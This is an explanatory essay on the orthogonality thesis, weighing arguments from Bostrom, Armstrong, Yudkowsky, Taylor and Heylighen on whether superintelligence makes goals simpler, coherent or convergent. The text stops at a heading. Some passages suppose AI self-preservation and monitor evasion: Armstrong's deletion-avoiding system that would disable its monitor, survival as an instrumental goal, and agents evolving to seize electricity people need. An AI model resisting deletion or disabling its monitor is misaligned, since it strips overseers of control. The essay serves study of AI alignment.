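# Would superintelligence make goals simpler or more alike? The orthogonality thesis, its critics and the place of Occam's razor

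## What the claim says, and the concepts needed to judge it

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers ask what such a mind would want, since it could presumably get much of what it wanted. Some people expect that a good enough thinker would reason its way to the correct values, and that those values would be simple and the same for every thinker able to find them.

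A respectable argument supports this expectation. Competent reasoners agree about arithmetic whatever their upbringing. Physicists from rival countries agree about the mass of the electron, and when two theories fit the measurements equally well, they prefer the simpler one, a preference known as Occam's razor. Such agreement tends to grow with ability, because a long division has many possible wrong answers but only one right one. A far better reasoner should make fewer errors still. If some human disagreements about values come from ignorance or bad inference, that reasoner would avoid them, and it is hard to say in advance why agreement should extend to all facts but no further into values.

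Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the first half of this argument some experimental support. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) describes how he and his student Daniel Bobrow wrote out small Turing machines (very simple idealized computers) and looked at what they did. Among the first few thousand, some machines stopped, many erased their input and most fell into loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Minsky concluded that any mind that searches through simple processes will find arithmetic early, and that it will find no slightly different system to adopt instead. In a number system that skips 4, for example, 2 plus 2 must be 5, so 5 becomes even, and after enough repairs the system is ordinary arithmetic with the numbers renamed.

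Minsky called his own arguments "very weak", and parts of them are open to dispute. Narens (1997) accepts that a technological species needs ways to add, multiply and compare individual numbers, but doubts that it needs the set of all natural numbers, and offers a system that has these operations without that set. Minsky himself conceded a limit that matters more for the question of values. He expected aliens to share the *concept* of a goal, because every problem-solver has to manage its time, but he did not expect them to share our goals. He granted that we may be unable to sympathize with what very advanced aliens regard as important.

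Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known opponents of the idea, once took the step that Minsky left out. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he recalls reasoning that he had used his intelligence to build his own code of ethics, and that nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma (a standard puzzle about cooperation) to a chimpanzee. He concluded that superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality". He now calls this a wrong turn. The chimpanzee example shows that an elaborate ethics takes a certain amount of intelligence, but not that more intelligence is enough to produce one.

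### Three claims that come apart

The expectation conflates three effects that intelligence might have on goals. It might make one agent's goals simpler, or make them consistent with each other, which is usually called coherence. Or it might make different agents' goals the same, which is convergence.

Whether agents have simple goals is a separate question from whether they have similar ones. Suppose a laboratory builds a thousand agents and gives each a different one-line quantity to maximize. One agent makes paperclips, another calculates decimal places of pi, and another counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives these three examples. The agents' goals are about as simple as goals get, but no two agents have the same one. Now suppose the laboratory builds a single agent with all the values of a particular woman, including her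 loyalties, her taste in music and her mixed feelings about eating meat, and copies it a thousand times. The copies all have the same values, but nobody could write those values on a page.

Coherence is separate from both simplicity and similarity. An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has preferences that fit in one line but are circular. A ranking of ten thousand outcomes can be consistent even if it follows no short rule. Evidence that clever agents contradict themselves less therefore doesn't show that they want simple things or the same things as each other.

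### What counts as intelligence

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning in general. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reach a similar definition after reviewing dozens by psychologists and AI researchers. They write that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An earlier statement by 52 experts listed capacities such as reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, so a machine could count as intelligent even if it succeeds by means humans lack.

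Legg and Hutter include goals in their definition of intelligence because nobody could observe the intelligence of a mind that wanted nothing, and it would have no practical consequence. They admit that such a mind might still be intelligent in some abstract sense. In their formal framework, the environment sends the agent a reward signal, so the tester can set any task by deciding what earns reward. The full measure adds up the agent's performance over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the measure's breadth but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting. A high score means that the agent is good at pursuing whatever goals the tester assigns. Because the weights are part of the test, the score is no evidence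 that the agent's own goals are simple.

Other authors define intelligence differently. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) presents Wang's definition alongside Legg and Hutter's. For Wang, intelligence is the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. The disagreement that matters most here is over whether intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon distinguish instrumental intelligence, which finds ways to reach a given goal, from general intelligence, which can also examine the goal. A human whose upbringing had left her with a passion for counting sand could think about that passion and give it up, and they see no reason why a generally superintelligent machine could not do the same. John Danaher traces part of the dispute to professional habit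 in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. A philosopher may say that someone who longs to count every blade of grass is irrational, while an economist asks only whether that person's preferences are consistent and whether he acts on them.

Bostrom anticipates the objection with an example from Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains as most people do, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He will accept agony on Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom does not dispute this, because the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning.

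The choice of definition cannot settle the matter. If intelligence is defined to include good judgement about ends, every superintelligence is wise by definition, but we still have to ask whether a machine could be superb at prediction and planning without being intelligent in that richer sense. Such a machine would be just as powerful. This is why *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) holds that Legg and Hutter's definition measures what matters for control, because when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one better at achieving goals will typically succeed. The means-ends sense of intelligence is therefore the useful one here, although it cannot answer Müller and Cannon's question about reflection.

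### Goals, and how to write them down

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. A man may study medicine to earn money, and want the money for his children, whose welfare he wants for its own sake. Learning often changes instrumental goals. If the man finds that plumbers earn more, he may drop medicine, and an observer who thought medicine was his final goal would wrongly conclude that the information had changed his final goal. Agents can also act alike for instrumental reasons. Bostrom points out that many final goals give an agent a reason to stay in existence, so a thousand agents could all protect themselves and have no final goal in common.

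Decision theorists describe goals with a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When an agent is unsure what its acts will lead to, the standard theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out, tells it to choose the act with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

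Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs act $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

A game from Legg and Hutter illustrates the formula. Someone tosses two fair 50-cent coins, and the player guesses the number of heads. A correct guess wins both coins, worth a dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. One head comes up half the time, and two heads come up a quarter of the time. If a player gives the dollar a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, guessing "one" has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ and guessing "two" has ¼, so she guesses "one". A second player wants to win nothing, so his utilities are swapped. For him "one" is still worth ½, but "two" is worth ¾, so he guesses "two" (or "none", which is just as good). The players have identical beliefs about the coins, and both calculate correctly. If the coins turned out to be biased, the quicker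 player would notice sooner and play better, but this wouldn't make the players' goals any more alike.

Utilities represent how strongly an agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as the order of preference. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker has to decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose she assigns a utility of 10 to walking dry and unencumbered, 5 to carrying the umbrella and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella then has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the ranking of outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Two agents could thus agree on every fact and on the ranking of outcomes and still act differently, because they disagree about how much better some outcomes are than others. Full convergence of goals is a demanding standard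 because it would require agreement on this too.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences among lotteries obey certain axioms, some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

One of the axioms is transitivity, which the circular taste for tea, coffee and cocoa violates. People connect intelligence with coherence because of the theorem, but it is easy to read too much into it. It doesn't limit what the agent prefers, so an agent that values paperclips can satisfy the axioms as well as one that values human happiness. Several philosophers cited in the encyclopedia have also objected that an agent whose preferences fit a utility function need not have one in its head. The axioms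 have critics too. Warren Quinn imagined a man wired to a machine with a thousand settings that gradually become more painful. He receives $10,000 for every step up and can never turn the dial back. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so each step looks worth taking, yet he may reasonably prefer the start to the excruciating end. If his preferences are permissible, perfect reasoning doesn't require transitivity.

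A utility function also has to be defined over outcomes, and these depend on the agent's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to represent the world and state its goals. The encyclopedia gives the example of a shopper who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racquet. "I bring a bathing suit to the beach" is specific enough to be an outcome, but "I have a bathing suit" is not, because its value depends on whether her friends are going to the beach or to the tennis courts. The problem is harder for an agent that keeps learning, because if it replaces its old concepts with better ones, it has to decide what a goal stated in the old ones now refers to.

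Ontology affects simplicity too. Simplicity here means a short description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a chosen language. "Count the grains of sand on Boracay" looks short because English already contains the words, but specifying the island alone in the language of particle physics would take a great many bits. Calculating the decimal places of pi is a better candidate for a simple goal, since a short program can do it. Short descriptions are scarce, but there are still 1,024 different strings of ten bits and more than a million of twenty. A force that pushed all agents toward short goals would therefore leave room for many different goals, unless it pushed every agent to the same shortest goal in the same language.

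### From facts to values

The most ambitious version of the expectation is that a superintelligence could deduce the right values from what it knows about the world. David Hume's remark about "is" and "ought" is an objection to this. He observed that writers on morality move without notice from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, a deduction that seemed to him "altogether inconceivable". On the dominant twentieth-century reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes along with its rivals, no statement about what ought to be follows from statements of fact alone. For example, the fact that arsenic kills people doesn't entail that the cook ought to keep it out of the soup. That conclusion also requires the premise that the cook ought not to kill people.

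Some scholars read the passage more narrowly, as a point about how people first come by moral ideas, for which they need feeling as well as reasoning. The logical point holds whether or not Hume made it. A mind that knew all of physics would still need at least one premise about what ought to be before it could deduce another, and two minds that started from different premises of this kind could reason flawlessly and never agree. The gap does not rule out that moral truths exist, or that a very able mind might recognize them by some means other than deduction from facts. Hume also held that reason cannot evaluate ends at all, so that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. That claim is much stronger than the logical one and needs its own defence.

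### Could, would, and good for whom

Arguments about superintelligence often confuse the goals it could have with the goals it would probably have. The orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, is about possibility. He adds in a footnote that it does not imply that engineers would find every combination easy to build. Which goals are probable depends on who builds the superintelligence and how, and on what happens to it afterwards. Bostrom's further claim that an AI that counts sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values is about probability, and a proof that the sand-counter is possible would not support it.

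Even if all superintelligences converged on the same, morally correct values, the outcome might not be good for humans. Müller and Cannon mention the case in which the most ethical course of action is to end the human species. They doubt that we should call that a risk, though the people affected might call it one. It could also be sensible to act as if the orthogonality thesis were true even if it is false. Danaher has some sympathy for the view that moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, but he thinks the philosophy is too unsettled to rely on, so he recommends that people proceed for now "as if" the thesis were true.

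## The orthogonality thesis, and the objection that goals and beliefs are not separate

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. He calls these "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal means at right angles, so an agent's place on one axis does not fix its place on the other. Each point represents a logically possible agent. One point could be a dim agent that wants to count grains of sand, and another could be an agent with the same goal that is intelligent enough to run the world economy. The picture is loose, since goals have no natural order.

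Bostrom offers the thesis partly to correct our habit of judging all minds by human ones. The brains of the political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill had the same layered structure and the same types of neuron. The two would be close neighbours in the space of all possible minds, though they seem to us about as different as two people can be. Our sense of what a clever mind would naturally want comes from human minds, which occupy only a small part of that space. An alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring because it would be a product of evolution, but an artificial mind need not care about any of them.

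He allows for some gaps in the graph. Complex goals take up memory, so a very simple system, such as a thermostat, can't have them. An agent's goals must also connect with the way it makes decisions. A long essay on human values saved to a robot vacuum cleaner's disk would not become the vacuum cleaner's goal unless the machine used it to choose what to do, which would take processing power and perhaps intelligence. Finally, an agent that can modify itself may not stay where it is on the graph, and a very intelligent one that urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long.

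Limits on memory and processing rule out complicated goals only for unintelligent agents. Of Bostrom's caveats, only the one about agents that want to be stupid rules out any goal for a superintelligence. Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

### From an impossible agent to a buildable one

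Bostrom argues for the thesis only briefly. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), tries to build the case in stages. He begins with the varied morals of scientists. Darwin was a humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski became the Unabomber. The sample is small, hand-picked and entirely human, and Armstrong treats it only as a hint.

Armstrong then narrows the claim, because he thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as proving the Gödel statement of the being one would be if one were more intelligent. A Gödel statement for a reasoner is, roughly, a true sentence which that reasoner cannot prove, so the goal changes whenever the agent improves. Armstrong excludes such goals, along with goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that would fill five planets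 if written down or one that the agent would need twenty years to look up. He allows impossible goals, since an agent could devote itself to refuting modus ponens (the rule that if P implies Q, and P is true, then Q is true) even though it would never succeed. Because anyone can make an agent less intelligent, Armstrong only has to show that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any of the remaining goals.

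He starts from AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter describes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. At each step AIXI receives an observation and a reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime, without knowing what kind of world it is in. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI treats every computable combination of an environment and a reward rule as a hypothesis, and gives simpler hypotheses exponentially more weight. If the shortest program for one hypothesis has 10 bits and the shortest program for another has 13, the simpler one starts with 2³ = 8 times the weight. AIXI then discards the hypotheses that conflict with its observations and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those that remain. No agent has a higher expected reward under this weighting, though a specialist may beat AIXI in a particular environment. No computer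 can run AIXI, because that would require knowing what every possible program eventually does.

Armstrong uses AIXI because it works with whatever reward its designer chooses. The designer can turn any measurable goal into a reward. For example, he could reward the agent each time a new paperclip appears, or each time a new hospital bed does, and the agent would use the same procedure to pursue either. Armstrong also imagines a vast computer outside the universe that predicts events and advises an obedient agent inside it. In both cases, ideal planning leaves the choice of goal open. AIXI's preference for simplicity affects only its guesses about the world and about what earns reward.

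But rewards are a narrow kind of goal. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that a computable variant of AIXI can care only about its own sensory data, and that nobody could easily adapt it to care about making large diamonds in the outside world. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) partly removes this limit. It extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function (roughly, one to which the very distant future makes little difference) and proves that an optimal policy exists. But these functions depend only on the history of the agent's actions and perceptions, so diamonds that the agent never perceives still don't count.

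Armstrong then moves from an agent that can't exist to one that can. Suppose an AIXI-like super-agent with some goal G had to design the best possible machine for achieving G in our universe. The machine would be physically possible even though its designer is not. Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies the thesis must say that, for some goals, even this designer would fail. They must also say that a human society with a million years and enormous resources would fail, that no training regime or evolutionary history could produce the machine, and that a rich society that badly wanted G could not achieve it.

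The super-agent would certainly find the best possible machine for G, but it doesn't follow that that machine is as good at its job as the best machine for some other goal. A critic who thinks that high intelligence requires certain values will say that for the wrong G the super-agent can only produce a mediocre machine. The example of the rich society is more persuasive because it relies on the familiar fact that people with a strong enough incentive become very good at odd tasks.

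Armstrong next asks what goals engineers could give to an AI of human ability, if they could build one. If the AI consulted an explicit utility function, they could simply replace the function. Many systems, including neural networks and human brains, have no such separate part, so he offers other methods. Engineers could model an AI on any human, and humans have included religious saints, serial killers and self-cannibals. They could also use threats, as a gunman can force a clever person to put all her skill into filing papers without making her less clever. A single machine could combine a capable system whose overriding goal is to avoid deletion with a simple monitor that would delete it if it failed to make progress towards a goal G. The machine would pursue any goal that the monitor could measure.

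This device shows that a machine's behaviour could serve almost any measurable goal. But the machine may not have that goal as a final goal, because the capable part's only final goal is still to survive, and it would disable the monitor if it could. Armstrong replies that the capable part, if it were anything like a human, would soon adopt the monitor's aims as its own, as some hostages adopt their captors' aims, but how hostages behave is weak evidence about machines.

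He thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman AI, because the process that creates a superintelligence might be unable to produce one with certain goals. He distinguishes two ways this could happen. Under *convergence*, every superintelligence that humans design would end up with one of a few goals, fewer than humans have. *Incompleteness* is the weaker claim that there are large categories of goals no such superintelligence could have, which would be enough to refute the thesis.

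Armstrong argues against convergence by considering what an AI's builders would do. Someone who wants an AI to have goal G, and suspects that it will drift towards other goals, will do everything he can to prevent this. Convergence requires nearly all such builders to fail, and to end up with similar goals when they do, although errors usually lead to different results. Armstrong admits that his arguments work less well against incompleteness, since some goals could be impossible for a superintelligence to have even if most are not.

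Armstrong also argues from what he calls an Oracle, a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about the consequences of decisions. If engineers could build one, they could connect it to an AI of human ability with goal G. This AI would ask the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and choose the best, so the pair would amount to a superintelligence with goal G. But an agent of only human ability might not think of the right options to ask about. Armstrong also assumes that engineers can separate the ability to predict from any goals that came with it, which critics of the thesis dispute. For agents that humans could build, he defends only the claim that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on final goals. He thinks his arguments make this claim more likely, but he does not claim to have proved the thesis for such agents.

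### Making paperclips for pay

Yudkowsky argues for the thesis from a similar observation about incentives. If aliens credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we could easily work out how to make a great many. We would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for a plan with a high number. We would also remember to eat, and would pay for research into metals if that increased output. How many paperclips a plan would produce is a question of fact, so a machine could answer it equally well without being paid, and could act on the answer because it wanted paperclips.

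The weak form of the thesis is that such a machine exists somewhere among the possible designs. The strong form adds that the machine needn't be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, because the only difficulty in pursuing a goal comes from the goal itself. Some goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even, are impossible even for a paid agent, and Arbital does not count this against the thesis. The strong form would be false if a paperclip maker could go on wanting paperclips only because something stopped it from noticing how pointless they are, and this blind spot made it a worse engineer than a superintelligence working for pay. It would also be false if a paperclip maker found it especially hard to build successors that shared its goal, while a kindly agent did not.

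Jessica Taylor, a critic of the thesis who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, restates the strong form in terms of the length of computer programs:

$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) + c$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program for something, and $c$ is a constant. As an invented example, suppose the machinery for learning and planning takes 1,000,000 bits, a goal takes 5,000, and joining them takes 1,000. The agent then takes about 1,006,000 bits. A more complicated goal makes the total longer, but a given goal adds the same amount whatever intelligence it is combined with. Taylor's version differs slightly from Yudkowsky's, because a short program can take a very long time to run, so an agent could be easy to describe but far too slow to be useful.

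Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible specifications, and anyone who says that no mind has some property has that many chances to be wrong. One objection is that the same argument would show that some minds believe that 2 + 2 = 5. He largely accepts this, but says that such minds could still be weak or badly hampered, so the argument from numbers supports only a very weak version of the thesis. He thinks a preference for paperclips is different, because an agent that gets its sums wrong will build bad machines, while an agent that prefers paperclips can estimate the effects of its plans as well as anyone. This reply supports the strong form of the thesis only if an agent can keep its preferences from interfering with its view of the facts.

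### Possible goals and likely goals

Even the strong form of the thesis is about which agents are possible and how well they would work, not which agents people will probably build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also interprets the thesis narrowly, as the claim that skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal, whether human welfare, the moral good or a dislike of power.

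Some people in the effective altruism movement complain that their colleagues confuse what is possible with what is likely. They say some colleagues defend the claim that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, which is hard to deny, and then argue as if they had shown that it will probably have an inhuman one. Others treat intelligence and goals as statistically unrelated, as if a superintelligence's goals were drawn at random from an enormous space in which few goals are compatible with human survival. The word "orthogonal" encourages this confusion because statisticians use it to mean uncorrelated. Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that intelligence rules out few goals, or that knowing a system is intelligent barely helps us judge which goals it is likely to have. His arguments support only the first reading.

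The complaint is fair. Statistical independence doesn't fit with Bostrom's own remark that simple goals would be easier to build than human-like ones, since easier goals should, other things being equal, turn up more often. The thesis could also be true in a world where intelligence and humane goals are strongly correlated. That could happen if nearly all developers wanted machines that people can live with and were able to build them, or if the easiest route to general intelligence were to copy human brains.

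All of this is consistent with the thesis as Bostrom states it. He lists several ways to predict what a superintelligence would want or do, despite the range of possible goals. If its designers are competent, we can look at what they intended. If it was made by scanning a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. Even if we know nothing about its final goals, we can ask what would help it achieve most of the goals it might have. Armstrong says that for AI designers the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone will not guarantee good goals. The warning doesn't establish how likely a bad outcome is.

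### Goals that shift with intelligence

Taylor's own position is the *obliqueness thesis*, which holds that becoming more intelligent tends to change what an agent wants without leading all agents to the same goals. She rejects both strong orthogonality and the opposite view, that goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. She also doubts that agents divide neatly into beliefs, which converge as intelligence grows, and values, which are independent of it.

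One of her arguments is that the consistency of an agent's preferences tends to depend on its intelligence. Maximizing expected utility in a complicated world takes far more computation than any limited agent can perform, so a weak agent will tend to have inconsistent preferences. According to some well-known arguments, a highly intelligent agent will tend to have consistent ones. If so, two corners of Bostrom's graph are nearly empty, the one for unintelligent agents with consistent preferences and the one for highly intelligent agents with inconsistent preferences. An agent that went from low intelligence to high would then have to change its preferences along the way.

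Bostrom's caveats about memory and processing already partly concede that stupid agents can't have some goals, and Armstrong's version of the thesis covers only highly intelligent agents. But if great intelligence and chaotic preferences can't go together for long, the thesis does have to be narrowed, and "more or less any final goal" has to mean any reasonably coherent goal. A paperclip maximizer can still be perfectly coherent, so the objection limits the form of a superintelligence's goals and leaves their content open.

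Taylor also argues that a goal is cheaper to specify if it uses machinery that the agent already has. Animals without the brains for social life are unlikely to have the values of social animals, and animals that can't do mathematics won't value mathematical beauty as mathematicians do. Suppose that it takes 50,000 bits to specify a love of elegant proofs from scratch, but that a mathematical mind already contains 45,000 of those bits in the machinery it reasons with. Giving that mind the goal adds only 5,000 bits. Taylor's sum of code lengths then needs another term:

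$$K(\text{agent}) \approx K(\text{intelligence}) + K(\text{goal}) - K(\text{shared}) + c$$

If some process for producing agents favours short programs, as AIXI's weighting of hypotheses does, each bit that a goal shares with the machinery of intelligence doubles the agent's weight. A goal that shares many bits would then turn up far more often in intelligent agents than an equally long goal that shares none.

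Yudkowsky's version of the strong form survives this argument, because sharing can only make an agent's program shorter. If the planning machinery accepts a goal from outside, a designer can always write the goal out in full, although the program will be longer than it would be with sharing. A goal can therefore add less than its own length to the program, but it never has to add more. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, since he claims only that a goal brings no difficulty beyond its own. The argument does refute Taylor's version, in which the lengths simply add up, and it undermines any forecast that treats a machine's goals as independent of how the machine thinks.

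Taylor has further arguments, including one about what happens to a goal when an agent revises the concepts in which it states the goal. She doesn't claim to know how large the overall effect is, but her rough guess is that goals and intelligence are about three degrees from full convergence. She admits that it is unclear what this number means. One of her readers suggested 60 degrees, but nobody has proposed a way to measure the angle.

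### Two farmers who plant the same crop

Another of Taylor's arguments is that beliefs and values are partly interchangeable. Imagine a farmer who thinks that a wet summer and a dry summer are equally likely. A field of rice is worth 4 to her if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry. A field of millet is worth 3 if the summer is dry and nothing if it is wet. Her expected utilities are:

$$EU(\text{rice}) = \tfrac12 \times 4 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 2 \qquad EU(\text{millet}) = \tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 3 = 1.5$$

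She plants rice. Her neighbour gives the wet summer double the weight that she gives it, which makes his probabilities ⅔ for wet and ⅓ for dry. But he cares only half as much about anything he harvests in a wet summer, so rice is worth 2 to him at best:

$$EU(\text{rice}) = \tfrac23 \times 2 + \tfrac13 \times 0 = \tfrac43 \qquad EU(\text{millet}) = \tfrac23 \times 0 + \tfrac13 \times 3 = 1$$

He plants rice too. His expected utility for every crop is two-thirds of hers, so they would agree about any other crop. They would also agree after hearing a weather forecast. Suppose that forecasters predict drought three times as often before a dry summer as before a wet one, and that they predict drought this year. The first farmer lowers her probability of a wet summer to ¼, so she values rice at 1 and millet at 2.25. Her neighbour lowers his to ⅖ and values rice at 0.8 and millet at 1.8, so both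 switch to millet.

The trick works for any number of possible worlds. If you multiply the weight of a world by a positive number and divide all utilities in that world by the same number, the agent's choices stay the same. One could even say that all agents have the same utility function and differ only in what they believe will satisfy it. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell which part is belief and which is value. Taylor infers that if intelligence affects an agent's beliefs, as it surely does, it would be odd for the agent's values to be entirely unaffected. She considers this argument weaker than her argument from coherence.

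She also points out that Yudkowsky's aliens example uses the same trick. He can't easily get his readers to want paperclips for their own sake, so he gives them an unusual belief about payment. Anyone who accepts the example accepts that a belief can stand in for a desire. A more intelligent person would also keep revising beliefs about what the aliens would pay for, and change strategy accordingly. The reply is that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has no beliefs about payment to revise, though it may have to decide what counts as a paperclip.

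Belief and value are no longer interchangeable when evidence changes one but not the other. Suppose the neighbour's lack of interest in wet-summer harvests is permanent, and both farmers study the local records and find that half of all summers are wet. The first farmer learns nothing new and goes on planting rice. Her neighbour corrects his probability to ½, but the records give him no reason to care more about harvests in wet summers. Rice is now worth ½ × 2 = 1 to him and millet is worth 1.5, so he plants millet.

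A defender can therefore say that values are whatever learning doesn't change. Taylor anticipates this kind of reply. She accepts that one could try to divide an agent's mind into a part that changes with reflection and a part that doesn't, but she doubts that real agents can be divided so neatly. Human beings, for example, pick up many of their values through language and argument, and some people change how they live after thinking about ethics, as the philosopher Peter Singer did. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find fixed human values and copy them into a machine, but less of one for the weak thesis, which requires only that each goal have at least one possible agent design and allows that human brains may not be such a design.

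### Intelligence that evolved along with its values

Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further than Taylor and argues that no intelligence could work in the real world if its values were separate from its knowledge. His model is the living organism. An animal that spits out bitter berries avoids deadly poisons. The bitter taste is a value, because the animal dislikes it, but it also works as a prediction that the berry will do harm. Vision likewise picks out dangers and opportunities and ignores most of the background. Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

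Heylighen thinks that artificial intelligence can't avoid this because of the frame problem, the impossibility of checking everything that might matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn. That makes 30⁶⁰ sequences over 60 turns, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world has far more possibilities than chess. An agent that first built a neutral model of the world and then used its utility function to compare every course of action would never act. It needs a way to select in advance what is worth considering, and living things use their values for this. He thinks that an AI with a single overriding goal, such as making paperclips, would lose this guidance and could not be very intelligent.

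Chess programs are evidence that the conclusion is too strong. They beat the best human players without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they estimate which positions are promising. Those estimates depend on values, as Heylighen uses the word, but the only value the programs need is winning at chess. Antichess, a variant in which a player wins by losing all his pieces, requires different estimates, and programmers have built strong programs for it too. An intelligent agent does need a sense of what matters, but what matters depends on its goal, so a paperclip maker would need to notice what matters for making paperclips.

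Heylighen can reply that chess is a closed game with fixed rules, and that nobody has shown that a single goal could guide an agent through the open world. That is a reasonable doubt about how easy it would be to build a paperclip maximizer. But the organisms in his own account got their values from natural selection, which favours survival and reproduction whether or not the results are kind. He also concedes that if AI agents could copy themselves with variations, selection might give them values that conflict with ours, such as a desire for the electricity that people need. Such agents would be intelligent without sharing our goals, which is the sort of combination the weak thesis allows.

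Heylighen is more optimistic about language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. He thinks they absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from human writing. He says a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in ordinary writing would make that a plausible next step. This argument is about what one kind of AI will probably do, so it could be right even if the weak thesis is true. But the chance of such a suggestion is probably not zero, because human writing also includes the schemes of fictional villains, and a system that predicts text well has to be able to continue those too.

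A more modest conclusion is that separating goals from the rest of a mind is possible but makes it slower. The essay *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, meaning that engineers could build an AI for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, meaning that a finished AI could switch goals while running. A satellite navigation system is orthogonal at runtime because it can search its map for a route to any address. A commuter who has learned only the turns between home and office gets to work with almost no thought, but doesn't know how to get anywhere else. According to the essay, planning everything afresh is so slow that developers often train AI systems to act more like the commuter. What such a system has learned for one reward may be of little use for another.

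This is a good reason to doubt that one could replace a trained system's goal and expect the system to work as well as before. It doesn't count against the weak thesis, since another commuter could have learned the way to any other office. It doesn't refute the strong form by itself either. Even if goals and skills can't be separated in any efficient agent, an efficient paperclip maker and an efficient philanthropist might each combine them differently and be equally good at what they do. The strong form fails only if some goals are harder than others to combine with efficient thinking.

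Yudkowsky puts the burden of proof on those who think goals and beliefs are not separate. He says that as of early 2017, every formal design for an agent that could reason about and modify itself left the choice of utility function free. These designs need far more computing power than anyone has, so a critic would have to claim that researchers could make them practical for agents that protect sentient life but never for agents that make paperclips. That claim sounds arbitrary, but designs that no one can run are weak evidence about what efficient agents will be like.

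Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Arbital that Yudkowsky was far too confident in giving the thesis a probability of 99%. Yudkowsky suggested counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could reach about 95% of the cognitive efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the gap should shrink towards zero as agents become more sophisticated. He thought 99% was too high even if the paperclip maximizer only had to be half as efficient, though on that standard he would have said "very likely". According to the entry, he takes seriously the possibility that trainers can properly supervise only goals that concern an agent's own sensory data, so that powerful agents could not stably hold goals about anything else. He was therefore mainly worried about human values, which he thinks are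 much more likely than paperclip maximizing to turn out to be incompatible with efficient intelligence.

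## What more computing power settles, and what it leaves open

More computing power would certainly help a machine draw inferences, learn from evidence and keep its preferences consistent, but it is much less clear that it would lead different machines to the same goals. One way to picture such agreement is to imagine a super-logic, a single highest form of reasoning that humans apply badly and a powerful enough machine would apply perfectly. Any two machines that mastered it would reach the same conclusions, including about what to want.

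### Deduction

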